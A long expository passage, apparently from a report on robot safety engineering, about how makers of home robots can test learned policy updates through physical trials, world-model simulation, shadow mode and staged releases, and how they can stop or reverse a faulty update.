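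More training sometimes lowered success rates. With data from only eight robots, success at stool assembly fell from 82% to 75%, and at phone packing from 79% to 71%. In an earlier stage of training, which used human corrections, success at stool assembly on the two test robots dropped from 63% to under 2% when all the corrections came from a single robot. The policy may have adapted too closely to that robot's surroundings and to one operator's habits. Tests on the robot that supplied the data might not have revealed the problem.

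Two robots are a small sample, however. One version of the phone-charging policy succeeded 43 times out of 60 on the first test robot and 28 times on the second. This was the largest gap among several dozen such pairs, so luck may have contributed, but slight differences between the robots' cameras or joints could also have caused it. The robots also worked at tables prepared for the experiment, and homes differ from one another much more than robots of the same model do.

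*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* points out that for claims about unfamiliar objects, the number of objects matters, not the number of trials. The same logic applies to homes. Suppose a maker runs 50 trials in each of 20 homes, and a tenth of the variation in results comes from differences between homes. Trials in the same home partly repeat the same information, so the 1,000 trials are worth only about 170 independent ones. Five trials in each of 200 homes would be worth about 710. Running the old and new policies in every home recovers some of the lost information, because a difficult kitchen then lowers the results of both.

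### Successful trials that are not safe

A robot can complete a task unsafely, for example by striking someone with its elbow while clearing the table. Several benchmarks from 2026 measured how often this happens, mostly in simulation. In *SafeStage* (2026), which tested four policies under different safety instructions, 71% of the successful attempts violated a safety requirement. Reminding the robot to be safe helped only a little. The scenarios contained deliberate hazards, so the figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary homes, but it shows that a success rate alone can miss many safety violations.

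Collisions occur in easier conditions too. *RoboPRO* (2026) recorded collision rates of 0.09 to 0.15 in uncluttered scenes, where robots hit furniture or other objects involved in the task. *OopsieVerse* (2026) tested NVIDIA's GR00T on simulated household tasks and found that it often damaged things while completing a task. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) compared 24 policies and found that their ranking by success differed from their ranking by safety. In a small trial on a real arm, it also found cases where the robot completed the task unsafely.

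Success and safety do not have to conflict. In *RoboPRO*, the policy with the highest success rate in cluttered scenes also had the fewest collisions overall. A safety score alone can also be misleading, because a robot that never moves would commit almost no violations. For one type of hazard in *SafeStage*, the policy with the fewest violations was also the least successful of the four. A maker needs the success rate, the safety score, and the share of trials that were both successful and safe.

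For the table-clearing robot, a home test suite could score these measures separately:

| Measure | Example of a trial | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | A dummy arm with force sensors reaches across the robot's path | Highest force, and how long contact lasts |
| Drops | The robot carries plates, glasses and knives | Drops per 1,000 items of each kind, and height of fall |
| Spills | The robot carries full cups of coloured water | Amount spilled, and whether a cup passed over a person's place |
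| Behaviour near children | A child-sized dummy grabs a glass or steps up behind the robot | Closest distance, arm speed at that moment, time to stop |
| Behaviour near pets | A dog-sized decoy runs under the arm or lies in the way | The same, and whether the robot's base touches it |

*SafeVLA-Bench* measures how serious a violation is in physical units such as newtons, millimetres and degrees. This is more useful than a pass or fail because a robot can get steadily closer to people for months before it touches anyone. The maker can also convert the measured distances to a scale from 0 to 1 and use them in N-SCORE, which can reveal a change in fewer trials than waiting for collisions.

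But N-SCORE compares averages, which can hide the rare motions that hurt people. The faster policy might stay farther from the dummy than the old one in most trials and still swing within two centimetres of its face more often. The maker should therefore also count approaches closer than a fixed limit and report the highest force in any trial. No such suite can reveal harm that occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours, because only a fleet in service runs for enough hours to detect it.

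Dummies also behave more predictably than children. A toddler may hang on to the arm, crawl under the table or put a toy in the gripper, and the maker can test only the situations its staff have thought of. Reports of near misses from homes are a good source of new situations to test. Each should become a permanent trial that every later policy has to pass.

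## Testing a new policy in simulation

Physical trials are too slow to confirm small improvements every week, and no responsible maker would use a real toddler to test whether its robot swings too close to children. In a simulator, the policy runs as it would on the robot, but a computer generates the camera images and the consequences of each movement. No one has to reset the room or risk getting hurt. Simulation also saves a lot of human work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites the paper on the robot policy OpenVLA, which reports that 2,500 physical trials took 100 hours of human work.

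### Physics simulators and world models

In a physics simulator, engineers describe each object's shape, weight and friction, and the program calculates what happens when the gripper closes. It also calculates forces, including how hard an arm presses against a person. But someone has to build every object, and cloth, liquids and people are hard to model. The images also look artificial, which can change what the policy does. Fixing this can take months of expert work, according to *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, a Google DeepMind study by Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025).

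A world model learns from recorded video instead. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World Model for Robot Learning*, write it as a probability:

p(xₜ₊₁, …, xₜ₊ₕ | xₜ, aₜ, …, aₜ₊ₕ₋₁, l)

Here, xₜ is the current state (usually the camera images), the a terms are the robot's next h actions, and l is the instruction. The model predicts the next h states from these. The actions matter most, because a model that always showed the cup landing safely, whatever the arm did, would be useless for testing even if its video looked convincing.

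### One test inside a world model

Suppose the maker of the 10,000 robots wants to know how often its faster policy succeeds in moving a glass from the table to a tray. The test runs as follows:

1. The tester chooses a starting image, such as a photograph of a real kitchen, and an instruction.
2. The policy receives both and outputs a short stretch of movement.
3. The world model generates the video frames that should follow from that movement.
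4. The policy receives these frames as if they came from its cameras and outputs the next movement. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until time runs out.
5. A judge looks at the video and marks it as a success or a failure. The judge is a person or a vision-language model, an AI model that can answer questions about images.
6. The tester repeats this from many starting images. The share of successes is the estimated success rate.

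Errors build up in step 4 because the world model has to continue from its own output. Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues (2026) explain in *Persistent Robot World Models* that such models train on real footage, so they never learn to handle their own small mistakes. A bowl that is slightly blurred in one clip gets blurrier in the next, and within seconds it can become a blob. The team reduced the problem by training a model on its own continuations and rewarding those closest to the real recording. The new version beat the original in about 98% of comparisons, but its video still got worse over time.

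### Correlation and rank violation

To find out whether a simulator can be trusted, researchers test several policies both in the simulator and on real robots, then usually report two numbers.

The first is the Pearson correlation between simulated and real success rates. It is 1 if the points lie on a rising straight line and near 0 if there is no linear relationship. The second is the mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV:

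MMRV = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| · vᵢⱼ

R is a policy's real success rate, n is the number of policies, and vᵢⱼ is 1 if the simulator puts policies i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Each policy contributes the largest difference in real success rate between it and any policy that the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it. A perfect ranking gives 0.

In this invented example, the simulator confuses the two best policies:

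| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate | Largest violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | 90% | 60% | 0.10 |
| Faster candidate | 80% | 65% | 0.10 |
| Early prototype | 50% | 30% | 0 |

A maker that relied on this simulator would replace its policy with a worse one, even though the correlation (0.93) and the MMRV (0.07) both look good. Most of the correlation comes from the prototype, which performs so badly that almost any simulator would rank it last. A maker that releases weekly updates has to compare versions that are much closer in performance.

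Neither number measures whether the simulated rates are correct. If a simulator underestimated every policy's rate by exactly 30 percentage points, it would still have a correlation of 1 and an MMRV of 0.

### How well simulated rankings match real ones

Choromanski and colleagues adapted Google's video generator Veo to follow a robot's movements and show the scene from four cameras at once. They compared its results with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a Gemini Robotics policy on five tasks with a two-armed robot. In familiar scenes, the simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its success rates correlated strongly with the real ones. However, the simulated rates were too low. Each simulated episode lasted only eight seconds, and people judged the videos.

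The team then used an image editor to add things the policy had not seen in training, such as soft toys, a coloured cloth or a new object to pick up, and built the same scenes in the laboratory. For the best policy, the simulator predicted fairly well which changes would reduce performance most, with a correlation of 0.86 and an MMRV of 0.06. The videos also showed why the policy failed. For example, when told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a more familiar banana. When the task involved new objects, all the policies did badly and the simulator was less able to distinguish between them.

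Other teams report similar agreement. In *WorldGym*, Quevedo, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found that success rates in their world model correlated highly with those of real robots, and that the model preserved the ranking of different policy versions, sizes and training stages. The summary site PaperNotes gives the correlation as 0.78. Bardhan and colleagues compared three policies on three tasks and measured a correlation of 0.80 with their original model and 0.82 with the improved one. The MMRV changed much more, falling from 0.053 to 0.006, but three policies are too few to conclude much from either measure.

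*GigaWorld-1* examined what makes a world model good at evaluating policies. Ma and colleagues compared seven world models on eight tasks and also used entries from more than 100 teams in a public competition. Their 324,000 "rollouts" are short segments, 20 to 30 per episode, so they make up about 11,000 to 16,000 complete episodes. Three people scored each episode on whether it ended like the real one and whether the video looked right. The best evaluators were the models that followed the robot's actions faithfully over long episodes, not those with the most realistic images. A maker should therefore not choose a simulator by how good its videos look, because a smooth, stable video can still show a glass arriving safely when the real one fell.

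### Errors that make a policy look better

A simulator that underestimates a policy's success can cause good updates to be rejected, while one that overestimates it can let bad updates through. There is some evidence that world models overestimate success for unfamiliar behaviour. *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model* (Quevedo, Liang and Yang, 2025), an earlier version of the WorldGym study, compared a world model's estimates with results from a physics simulator instead of real robots. The estimates were too low for a policy whose movements had helped train the world model, for example 0.56 instead of 0.72. The researchers then added random noise to the policy's movements to make them unfamiliar. With the least noise, the policy succeeded in 9% of attempts in the physics simulator and 50% in the world model. The world model still ranked the noise levels correctly, but it tended to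 produce false successes for movements unlike those in its training data.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) warns that a simulator tuned on familiar versions of a policy may misrank a version that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulation. For instance, if objects sometimes stick to the gripper in the simulator, a policy with a careless grip will look better than it is. This matters for updates because a new policy is meant to move differently.

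Settings that save computation can also reverse a ranking. Many world models start from random noise and refine it into a picture in several sampling steps, and fewer steps take less computation. Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, tested three policies inside five world models on 17 tasks. With ten steps, the correlation with real success was between 0.49 and 0.62. With two steps, it fell to between 0.15 and 0.21 for three of the models, which now ranked the policy Octo above OpenVLA, reversing their real order. These three still predicted about as well as before which tasks would be hard for a given policy, but they no longer compared policies reliably, which a promotion gate requires. The other two models, trained to make the next frame easier to predict, kept the right order with two steps, with correlations of 0.51 and 0.67. Each model was trained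 only once, so the exact figures could shift.

The judge also introduces errors. Scardecchia and Yang tested theirs, a vision-language model, on 48 real episodes that people had already labelled. It recognised all 24 successes but marked 6 of the 24 failures as successes. At those rates, a policy that succeeds 90% of the time would score 92.5% and one that succeeds 80% of the time would score 85%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7.5. The judge also received only the first, middle and last frames of each episode. Those may be enough to tell whether a carrot is on a plate, but they would not show an elbow hitting someone between frames.

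### Ranking versions without running them

Training produces many intermediate versions of a policy, and a maker has to choose which ones to test. The usual shortcut is to compare each version's predicted movements with recordings of successful attempts and pick the one with the smallest average error. But a version with many small, harmless deviations can score worse than one that copies the recordings almost perfectly except for a single mistake that would break a cup.

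Kim, Nah and Lee (2026), in *RACE*, correct for this in two ways. First, they measure how much successful recordings differ from one another in similar situations and allow that much deviation for free. Each kind of movement, such as position or rotation, then gets a score:

w = exp(−max(δ/η − 1, 0))

δ is the deviation from the recording and η the allowed deviation, so w is 1 within the allowance and falls beyond it. RACE combines these into one score p for each moment, in which the lowest w counts most. Second, it multiplies the scores together as the recording goes on:

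Cₜ = Cₜ₋₁ · pₜ

C starts at 1 before the first moment, and the final score is its average over all the moments. Suppose a recording has ten moments, and the policy scores 0.2 at one of them and 1 at the rest. The final score is 0.36 if the bad moment is the third and 0.84 if it is the ninth. An early mistake lowers the score more because the robot would probably never reach the later part of the recording.

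On eight simulated tasks, with 12 versions of the policy from each training run, RACE had a rank correlation of 0.83 with actual success, compared with 0.52 for the usual validation loss. It ranked the best version first in 44% of runs and in the top five in 95%. Its rankings also correlated positively with success on real robots. RACE is therefore useful for shortlisting versions for physical trials, but not for approving the final choice.

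RACE is poorly suited to the faster table-clearing policy. If the recordings show the old speed, it may count the intended change as a deviation. Recordings of successful chores also include few moments when a child grabs the arm, so the score is weak evidence of how the policy would respond.

### Finding dangerous behaviour and ruling it out

The strongest argument for simulation is that a maker can test scenes it could not safely stage. Choromanski and colleagues generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous request, and kept those in which the danger depended on what the robot did. In one, a person's hand was near a red block, and the simulated gripper touched the hand after the robot was told, "Quick, grab the red block!" In another, the robot closed a laptop that still had scissors lying on it. When the team rebuilt these scenes with props, the real robot behaved in the same unsafe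 way.

A maker could test every weekly candidate update in thousands of simulated scenes, made by editing toddlers, hot tea and glass tables into photographs of ordinary kitchens. Any failure would be a reason to hold the update and repeat the scene physically with a dummy. Even an inaccurate simulator is useful for this, because a false alarm would take only an afternoon to check.

A clean simulation result is much weaker evidence. The Google DeepMind study gives examples of unsafe behaviour that the simulator found, but no figure for how much it missed. None of the studies described here tests whether a simulator can show that a rare harmful contact will not happen, and they include far too few real trials to do so. At eight seconds each, 1,600 trials amount to about three and a half robot-hours, while the fault in the earlier examples occurs once in 100,000 robot-hours.

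Computing power alone cannot close this gap. To show with 95% confidence that a fault is rarer than once in 100,000 robot-hours, a maker would need about 300,000 hours without the fault, or 135 million eight-second episodes. Even if the maker ran them all, the result would hold only for the simulated world. World models are also weakest at simulating contact. Quevedo, Liang and Yang show an orange vanishing as the robot handles it, and in the Veo simulator an object appeared from nowhere during a grasp. Video can show that an arm touched a child, but it does not directly measure the force. A physics simulator calculates the force, but only as accurately as it models the child and the arm.

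### What an authority should ask for

Under the 2026 UN regulation on automated driving, manufacturers can already use simulation as part of a safety case. For home robots, an authority should accept simulation only for claims that the maker has checked against real-world results. Four kinds of evidence would help.

The maker should first show that the simulator can detect bad policies. It could deliberately train a policy that passes 10 centimetres closer to people, or one that grips glasses too loosely, and test it both in the simulator and with dummies. If the simulator's results don't distinguish these policies from the one in service, it is no use for deciding which updates to release, however well its results correlate with real ones.

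It should also re-create a random sample of the scenes that the simulator showed as safe. If 100 such scenes produce no harmful contact with a dummy, up to 3% of all the scenes shown as safe could still do so. This is modest assurance, but more than a collection of successful predictions provides.

The maker should keep the simulator, its number of sampling steps and its judge fixed while comparing versions. Otherwise, it could adjust the settings until its candidate passed. A world model used as the simulator is itself a neural network, so the maker should compare it with real trials again whenever its weights change.

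The maker should use real trials to correct the simulated success rate. Kim and colleagues mention methods that do this and give a confidence interval for real performance. In the simplest form, the maker runs the same 100 scenes in reality and in the simulator. Suppose the robot succeeds in 88 real scenes and 84 simulated ones, and the results differ in only four scenes. If the robot then succeeds in 82% of 1,000 further simulated scenes of the same kind, adding the four-point difference gives a corrected estimate of 86%, plus or minus about 4.5 percentage points. With the 100 real trials alone, the margin would be about 6.4 points. If the results differed in 20 scenes instead of four, this simple correction would be less precise than the real trials alone.

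The method works for common outcomes such as dropped plates, but it can fail for rare ones such as burns. If none of the 100 paired scenes contains a burn, in reality or in the simulator, the correction for burns is zero, even if the simulator simulates them inaccurately.

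## Releasing an update in stages

The faster policy has been tested in physical trials and simulation, but it has never cleared a table in an ordinary home. If the maker sent it to all 10,000 robots at once, any fault that the tests missed would reach every home. In a staged release, the maker sends the update to a small group first and widens the group only if the results are acceptable. Software engineers call the first group a canary, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas.

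*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to training by trial and error, recommends that after the simulator tests, the new controller run beside the old one without controlling the robot, and then go to a few robots in a canary release. The maker should release the update fully only after testing its monitoring and rollback (restoring the old version). For a home fleet, the canary release could start in staff homes, then expand to a small group of volunteers and then to wider groups.

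### Running the new policy silently

In silent running, or shadow mode, the old policy keeps control of the robot. The new policy receives the same camera images and instructions, and the robot records the movements the new policy would have made. The new policy cannot hurt anyone in this mode, so the maker can use every robot that has the computing power to run two policies and whose household agrees to the recording. The whole fleet would cover 40,000 hours of home life a day and would encounter toddlers and glass tables, which the test kitchen lacked.

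Silent running can reveal that the new policy crashes, reacts too slowly on the robot's own computer or commands speeds above the limit. It also shows in which scenes the two policies disagree most. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested silent running on a simulated robot arm with upgrades, some deliberately faulty. Isolated tests caught 60% of the regressions detected before activation, and silent running caught the other 40%. Unstable retrying, in which the arm repeats an action too often, appeared only in the silent runs because it depended on the timing of live camera data. The "live" data came from a simulation and the team chose the faults, so the 40% should not be taken as an estimate for real homes.

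Like old recordings, a silent run cannot show what would have followed from movements the robot never made. Suppose the new policy would have reached for a glass with a faster, flatter swing. The robot follows the old policy instead, so the next camera image shows the result of the old movement. Nobody learns whether the new swing would have tipped the glass or made the child beside it flinch. If the new policy plans about one second at a time, the log contains many one-second plans but never what the policy would have done after carrying one out.

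A new policy can disagree with the old one without being wrong. If it is meant to be faster, it will disagree for most of the job. The maker can still use the largest disagreements to choose scenes for the simulator or for physical trials with a dummy.

### Staff homes and volunteers

Staff homes are the first real households where the new policy controls a robot. Employees know how to stop the robot and can describe a fault precisely. Twenty robots working for a week give 560 robot-hours, enough to find faults that occur every few days, such as missing the charger or dropping cutlery from a wet tray. But staff are a poor sample of the public. They step back when the arm moves, and some may hesitate to report a problem that would delay their colleagues' release.

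Volunteer households use the robot in ways its designers did not expect, and they can find a frequent fault quickly, as Tesla's early-access drivers did in 2021. Late on 23 October, Tesla sent them a new version of its "Full Self-Driving" test software. The next morning they began to report false collision warnings and needless emergency braking, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* on the release. Tesla went back to the previous version less than a day after the release. Insurance Journal (2021) quotes Musk's explanation that internal testing cannot cover all hardware in all conditions, "hence public beta".

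Musk is right that company tests cannot cover everything, but the recall covered 11,704 vehicles, according to The Drive's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 12,000 Cars After Faulty FSD Beta Update*. That is more than the entire robot fleet in the example. A fault that appears overnight in a group that size would probably have appeared within days among a few hundred cars, and far fewer drivers would have had their cars brake for no reason in traffic.

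An early group also finds only what somebody regards as a fault. The feature that let Tesla's cars roll through stop signs was in test software version 2020.40.4.10, and Tesla planned to disable it only from early February 2022, according to Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*. The feature remained through more than a year of use by early-access drivers because the cars were doing what Tesla had designed them to do. A family may likewise be pleased that a robot clears the table faster and never mention that its arm now passes close to the baby's chair.

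### Wider groups and the whole fleet

Once the volunteers' results are acceptable, the maker can extend the update to perhaps 1,000 robots. *Physical AI* describes how to judge such a step, using the example of a fleet of laboratory robots that open vials. The maker sets the acceptance criteria beforehand and compares the updated robots with robots running the previous release over the same period. In homes, comparing over the same period matters most around holidays. If the update arrives in December, when households have more guests and more glasses on the table, breakages may rise under either release, and a maker that compared December with November would wrongly blame the update.

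The households that get the new policy first should be chosen at random from a pool of willing households, and the comparison group should come from the same pool. Otherwise the comparison partly measures how enthusiasts differ from everyone else.

As in physical trials, the criteria must also cover whether the robot still does its job, because a robot that freezes whenever someone enters the kitchen will have few contacts with people but may not finish its tasks.

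*RoboLineage* (2026), a system for tracking robot policies and their data, allows four decisions after an evaluation: deploy, hold, roll back or collect more data. It records each decision with the supporting evidence and which exact weights it applies to, and a person has to confirm any deployment or rollback. The option to collect more data is useful because many stages will end without a clear result, and a maker that can only pass or fail an update will be tempted to pass it if nothing bad happened.

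Releasing an update to the whole fleet is a further test, because the policy runs for enough hours to reveal rare faults only at that stage. Some robots will install the update late. For example, a robot stored over the winter may install it in spring, after the engineers monitoring this release have moved on to another. The maker should therefore start each robot's monitoring period on the day that robot installs the update.

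### How much each stage can show

Suppose the faster policy causes one harmful contact, such as an arm striking someone in the face, per 20,000 robot-hours. If each robot is active four hours a day, a fleet of 10,000 would average two such contacts a day, and a group of 100 would average one about every 50 days.

If such contacts occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in H robot-hours is e^(−λH). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below λ, the maker needs enough hours without a harmful contact to bring this chance down to 5%:

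H = ln(20) / λ ≈ 3 / λ

For a rate of one harmful contact in 20,000 robot-hours, H is about 60,000 robot-hours. That takes 150 days with 100 robots, 15 days with 1,000 and a day and a half with the whole fleet. If one harmful contact occurs in that time, the requirement rises to about 95,000 robot-hours. A maker that releases weekly would have 21 newer versions waiting by the end of the 150 days.

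The next table gives the chance that a fault causes at least one harmful contact during each stage of an invented schedule. It assumes four hours of work a day.

| Stage | Robots and days | Robot-hours | Fault once in 1,000 hours | Fault once in 20,000 hours | Fault once in 100,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff homes | 20 for 7 days | 560 | 43% | 3% | 0.6% |
| Volunteers | 100 for 14 days | 5,600 | 99.6% | 24% | 5% |
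| Wider group | 1,000 for 14 days | 56,000 | Nearly 100% | 94% | 43% |
| Whole fleet | 10,000 for 14 days | 560,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 99.6% |

Staging protects well against frequent faults. A policy that causes one harmful contact per 1,000 robot-hours would cause 40 a day across the whole fleet, but only about one every two and a half days among the volunteers, and the maker could stop the release at that stage.

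Releasing an update in stages helps less with rare faults. The first harmful contact comes after 20,000 robot-hours on average, whether 100 robots work those hours or 10,000. A small group reduces the further harm while the maker investigates. If the investigation takes five days, the whole fleet would cause about ten more harmful contacts, while 100 robots would probably cause none. A fault that occurs once in 100,000 hours has a slightly more than even chance of reaching the whole fleet undetected.

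Robots running the old policy presumably hurt someone occasionally too, so the maker also needs to know whether the new policy is worse. Detecting a doubling from one harmful contact per 20,000 robot-hours to two, with the usual 80% power, takes about 470,000 robot-hours with each policy. Even if the maker split the fleet evenly between the two policies, this would take more than three weeks.

### Learning from near misses

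Near misses are events that could have hurt someone but did not. The robot can record some itself, such as an emergency stop, an unexpected load on a joint or an arm passing within five centimetres of a person at speed. People signal others, for example when a remote operator takes over or a parent presses the stop button.

Near misses are useful because they are more common than injuries. Suppose there are 100 near misses for every harmful contact, or one near miss every 200 robot-hours. The maker could detect a doubling of that rate with about 4,700 robot-hours on each policy, which takes 12 days with 100 robots in each group. A two-week volunteer stage is long enough to detect this change, though far too short to measure injuries.

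The ratio of 100 is invented, and a new policy could change it. A faster arm might hit people more often even if it came close to them no more often than before, because they would have less time to move away. The maker should look at the speed and distance of each near miss as well as the total number.

Some dangerous faults leave no near misses in the robot's log. If the new policy fails to detect a crawling child, the robot neither stops nor records that the child was close. The maker can reduce this problem by checking a sample of recordings with separate person-detection software, and by giving households an easy way to report a movement that frightened them. For AI agents in general, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends logging the exact versions of the model and prompt, along with safety checks, alerts and human takeovers. It adds that the logs must protect privacy, which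 is harder when they include video from inside a home.

### Choosing the homes

An average over robots can hide a regression just as an average over tasks can. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 robots in the wider group have the current gripper and 100 have an older one. With the old policy, both kinds drop two items per 100 table clearings. The new policy lowers the rate to 1.5 for the current gripper but raises it to 4 for the older one. The average improves from 2 to 1.75, although the drop rate has doubled in homes with the older gripper.

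The same weights can produce different movements in robots that differ in camera position, fingertip wear or motor firmware, so the maker has validated only a particular combination of weights and hardware. *Physical AI* therefore recommends separate results for each configuration. Each robot also needs its own calibration check, because values from one machine may be wrong for another of the same model.

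Home layout and occupants matter at least as much as hardware. The early groups should include homes with narrow kitchens, glass tables, pets, and people who walk with a frame. Random selection may miss some of these. If 2% of households include someone with a walking frame, a random group of 100 homes has a 13% chance of containing none. The maker should set a minimum number for each kind of home and fill the remaining places at random.

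Three gripper versions, four kinds of layout and four kinds of household make 48 combinations, so a group of 100 robots has only about two for each. A more practical plan is to include each gripper version, kind of layout and kind of household at least once, and to use more robots for the combinations that engineers consider dangerous.

The exposure calculation applies separately to each kind of home. If a tenth of the 1,000 homes in the wider group have a toddler, those 100 homes supply only 400 robot-hours a day. Showing that harmful contacts in homes with toddlers are rarer than one in 20,000 hours would again take 150 days. A maker that reports 60,000 safe hours should also report how many of them came from homes with toddlers.

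Robots in workplaces can provide additional hours of testing. The Next Web reports that 1X has a partnership with the investment firm EQT to place up to 10,000 NEOs in EQT's companies between 2026 and 2030. Testing updates there first would reveal worn joints and failed installations before the updates reached homes, but it would show little about how the robots behave around toddlers, since few are present in warehouses and factories.

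### Trying a candidate with the old policy as a fallback

A robot can use a new policy only for particular skills and keep the old one ready. *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called ROBO-COP that works this way. For each job, an AI model called the orchestrator writes a short program that combines scripted movements with calls to a learned policy. The system saves its successful movements as training data, including those from jobs that later failed. When it has enough data and a skill keeps failing, it trains a candidate policy.

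The candidate then goes on trial during ordinary work, for up to 25 attempts at the task. For the skills it was trained to improve, the robot tries the candidate first, and the old policy or a scripted movement takes over if it fails. The system adopts the candidate only if it meets all of these conditions:

- Overall success at the task is no more than ten percentage points below the old policy's recent rate.
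- For every skill that an earlier update added, the candidate completes its attempts at a rate no more than ten points below the old policy's. The system skips this check for skills with fewer than five attempts.
- A reviewing AI model confirms from the records that the candidate itself achieved the intended skills. Unclear cases do not count in its favour.

The system can reject a candidate early but never adopts one early. If fewer than five attempts involve the candidate, the system discards it as untested.

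On ten simulated tasks, the orchestrator with a frozen policy succeeded in 64.8% of the final tests. A version that retrained after every 30 attempts and used each new policy without verification reached 65.8%. ROBO-COP reached 73.8% and rejected 5 of 12 candidate policies. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the trial period, because ROBO-COP also chose when to train. But some unverified updates clearly made performance worse. On a task that involved putting back a misplaced object, the success rate was 50% with unverified updates and 92% with the frozen policy.

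Here too, some tasks got worse even though the average improved. Of the six tasks on which ROBO-COP adopted an update, three ended with lower success rates than under the frozen policy, including one at 72% against 90%. More than half of the total gain came from a single block-sorting task, on which the frozen system's success rate had fallen to 6%. With 50 tests per task and one learning run, some of these differences may be due to chance, but the adoption rule is also lenient. A candidate that succeeds 72% of the time would pass the rule's first condition about one time in four, even if the old policy succeeds 90% of the time.

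Average success rose from 38.3% to 50.0% on three tasks with a real robot arm, where the trial lasted only ten attempts. All the gain came from the one task where the system adopted an update, and successes there doubled from 7 to 14 out of 20. On another task, the system had decided not to train, and when the team forced an update without verification, success fell from 40% to 20%.

Adopting a policy only after it has proved itself in service is sound for home robots, and being able to fall back on the old policy makes trying a new one less risky. However, the fallback helps only if the old policy can still repair the situation. It can pick up a spoon that the candidate missed, but it cannot undo the harm if the candidate spills tea on a child. The rule also measures success rather than harm, and 25 attempts are far too few to reveal rare events. *Physical AI* calculates that 20 successes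 without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a trial affects the robot's memory. The orchestrator takes notes on what works, and notes about a candidate's failures would later make it avoid the old policy after that policy was restored. The system therefore marks such notes as unverified after every adoption or rejection. A home robot that keeps notes about its household would need the same correction.

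### Knowing which policy a robot was running

During a staged release, the fleet runs at least two policies at once. If a robot hurts someone, the investigator has to know which policy was controlling it at the time. Ordinary release tools complicate this because a robot's digital identity changes whenever its software does. *ICAN-DEPLOY* (Qin, Boukhers and colleagues, 2026) describes the burden for a fleet of a million robots updated weekly, where a million new identities have to reach certification databases, insurers and regulators each week.

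ICAN-Deploy calculates the identity as a checksum of things a trial release doesn't change, such as the robot's operating rules and the names of its abilities. The checksum excludes each ability's version, but the log records every version change. In 100 trial releases on a simulated arm, the identity never changed. When the team included the versions in the checksum, each release produced three different identities.

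The team also made the monitoring software crash during 50 trial releases. With a specific safeguard, the arm returned to the old version every time, but without it, the trial version stayed active in all 50 cases after the trial had ended. This may be the most useful result for a robot maker, since without the safeguard a household could keep running a trial policy that the maker believes it has withdrawn.

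Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a robot's behaviour can change while its identity stays the same. A new version of "grasp", for example, may squeeze much harder. The researchers nevertheless argue that a robot certified once could receive any number of new versions under that certificate, as long as the names of its abilities stay the same. This proposal has the same weakness as the RXSWIN, because the name "clear the table" covers both the old policy and the faster one. An authority should therefore not accept it for learned policies. A home robot's log should record the machine's permanent identity and the version number of its weights.

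### Who goes first

Households in the early groups take a risk that benefits everyone else. If the true rate is one harmful contact in 20,000 hours, collecting 60,000 hours of evidence will cause three harmful contacts on average, however many robots are used. Each household's chance of being harmed is about 3% if 100 robots work for 150 days, and 0.3% if 1,000 robots work for 15 days. A small group is better while frequent faults are still likely, because the maker can stop after the first few. Once those faults are unlikely, keeping the group small for months only concentrates the remaining risk on fewer households.

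A maker can justify asking some households to receive an update first, since the alternative is to expose everyone at once, but those households need a real choice. 1X sells "Early Access" to NEO, which includes priority delivery, but choosing to get a robot early doesn't mean agreeing to receive every untested policy before other owners do. The maker should ask for that agreement separately, let households leave the early group without losing the robot, and rotate the group so that the same homes don't go first every week.

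In Wuhan, the developer of the SeeLight S1 humanoid chose its trial households differently. *全国首个家庭通用机器人在武汉开启体验* (武, 2026) reported in June that the developer planned to offer 100 free trial places in the third quarter to families with older people, children or pets. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reported that a first batch of 100 robots had already entered household testing, although the breakfast it describes took place in a model apartment. A maker needs results from such families. But a free robot is a strong inducement for a household that could not otherwise afford one, and others in the household share the risk with the adult who applies.

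Children, guests, cleaners and grandparents with dementia have not volunteered to test an update. Leaving homes with children out of the early groups would protect the children only until the update reached the remaining homes. If a tenth of the fleet's homes have a toddler, 1,000 toddlers would then be exposed to the new policy in the same week, with no evidence about how it behaves around them. It would be better to give these homes a small stage of their own, after the policy has passed in homes with only adults. For the first weeks, a parent would stay in the room while the robot works. This lowers the risk, but the stage would then provide little evidence about what happens when the parent leaves.

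Guests are easier to protect because their visits are short. The household could switch the robot off for the evening, or back to the old policy. The host may forget to do this, so the robot should also ask before it clears a table set for more people than usual. A light on the robot could show visitors that it is running a trial version.

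## Stopping and reversing an update

Suppose the faster policy has reached 1,000 homes when two families report on the same morning that the robot's arm swung past a child's face. The maker doesn't yet know whether the new policy is to blame. It can take four actions, alone or together:

| Action | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Halt the release | No further robot installs the new policy | The 1,000 robots keep running it |
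| Tighten the operating limits | The robots stop clearing tables | The new policy still controls every other chore |
| Enter a safe state | A robot ends its current job without endangering anyone | The new policy takes over again when the robot restarts |
| Restore the old version | The previous policy controls the robot | Whatever the new policy has already done |

Halting the release delays the update by a few days for the other 9,000 households, so one credible report should be enough to justify it. Tightening the limits means the robot stops doing a chore that people paid for, much as Waymo's limits stopped its passengers from travelling on freeways. Restoring the old version is also a behavioural update, and it brings back any faults that the new version had corrected. If the old policy dropped hot pans and the new one swings too close to children, neither should clear tables, and the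 maker has to switch the task off until it has a third version that fixes both faults.

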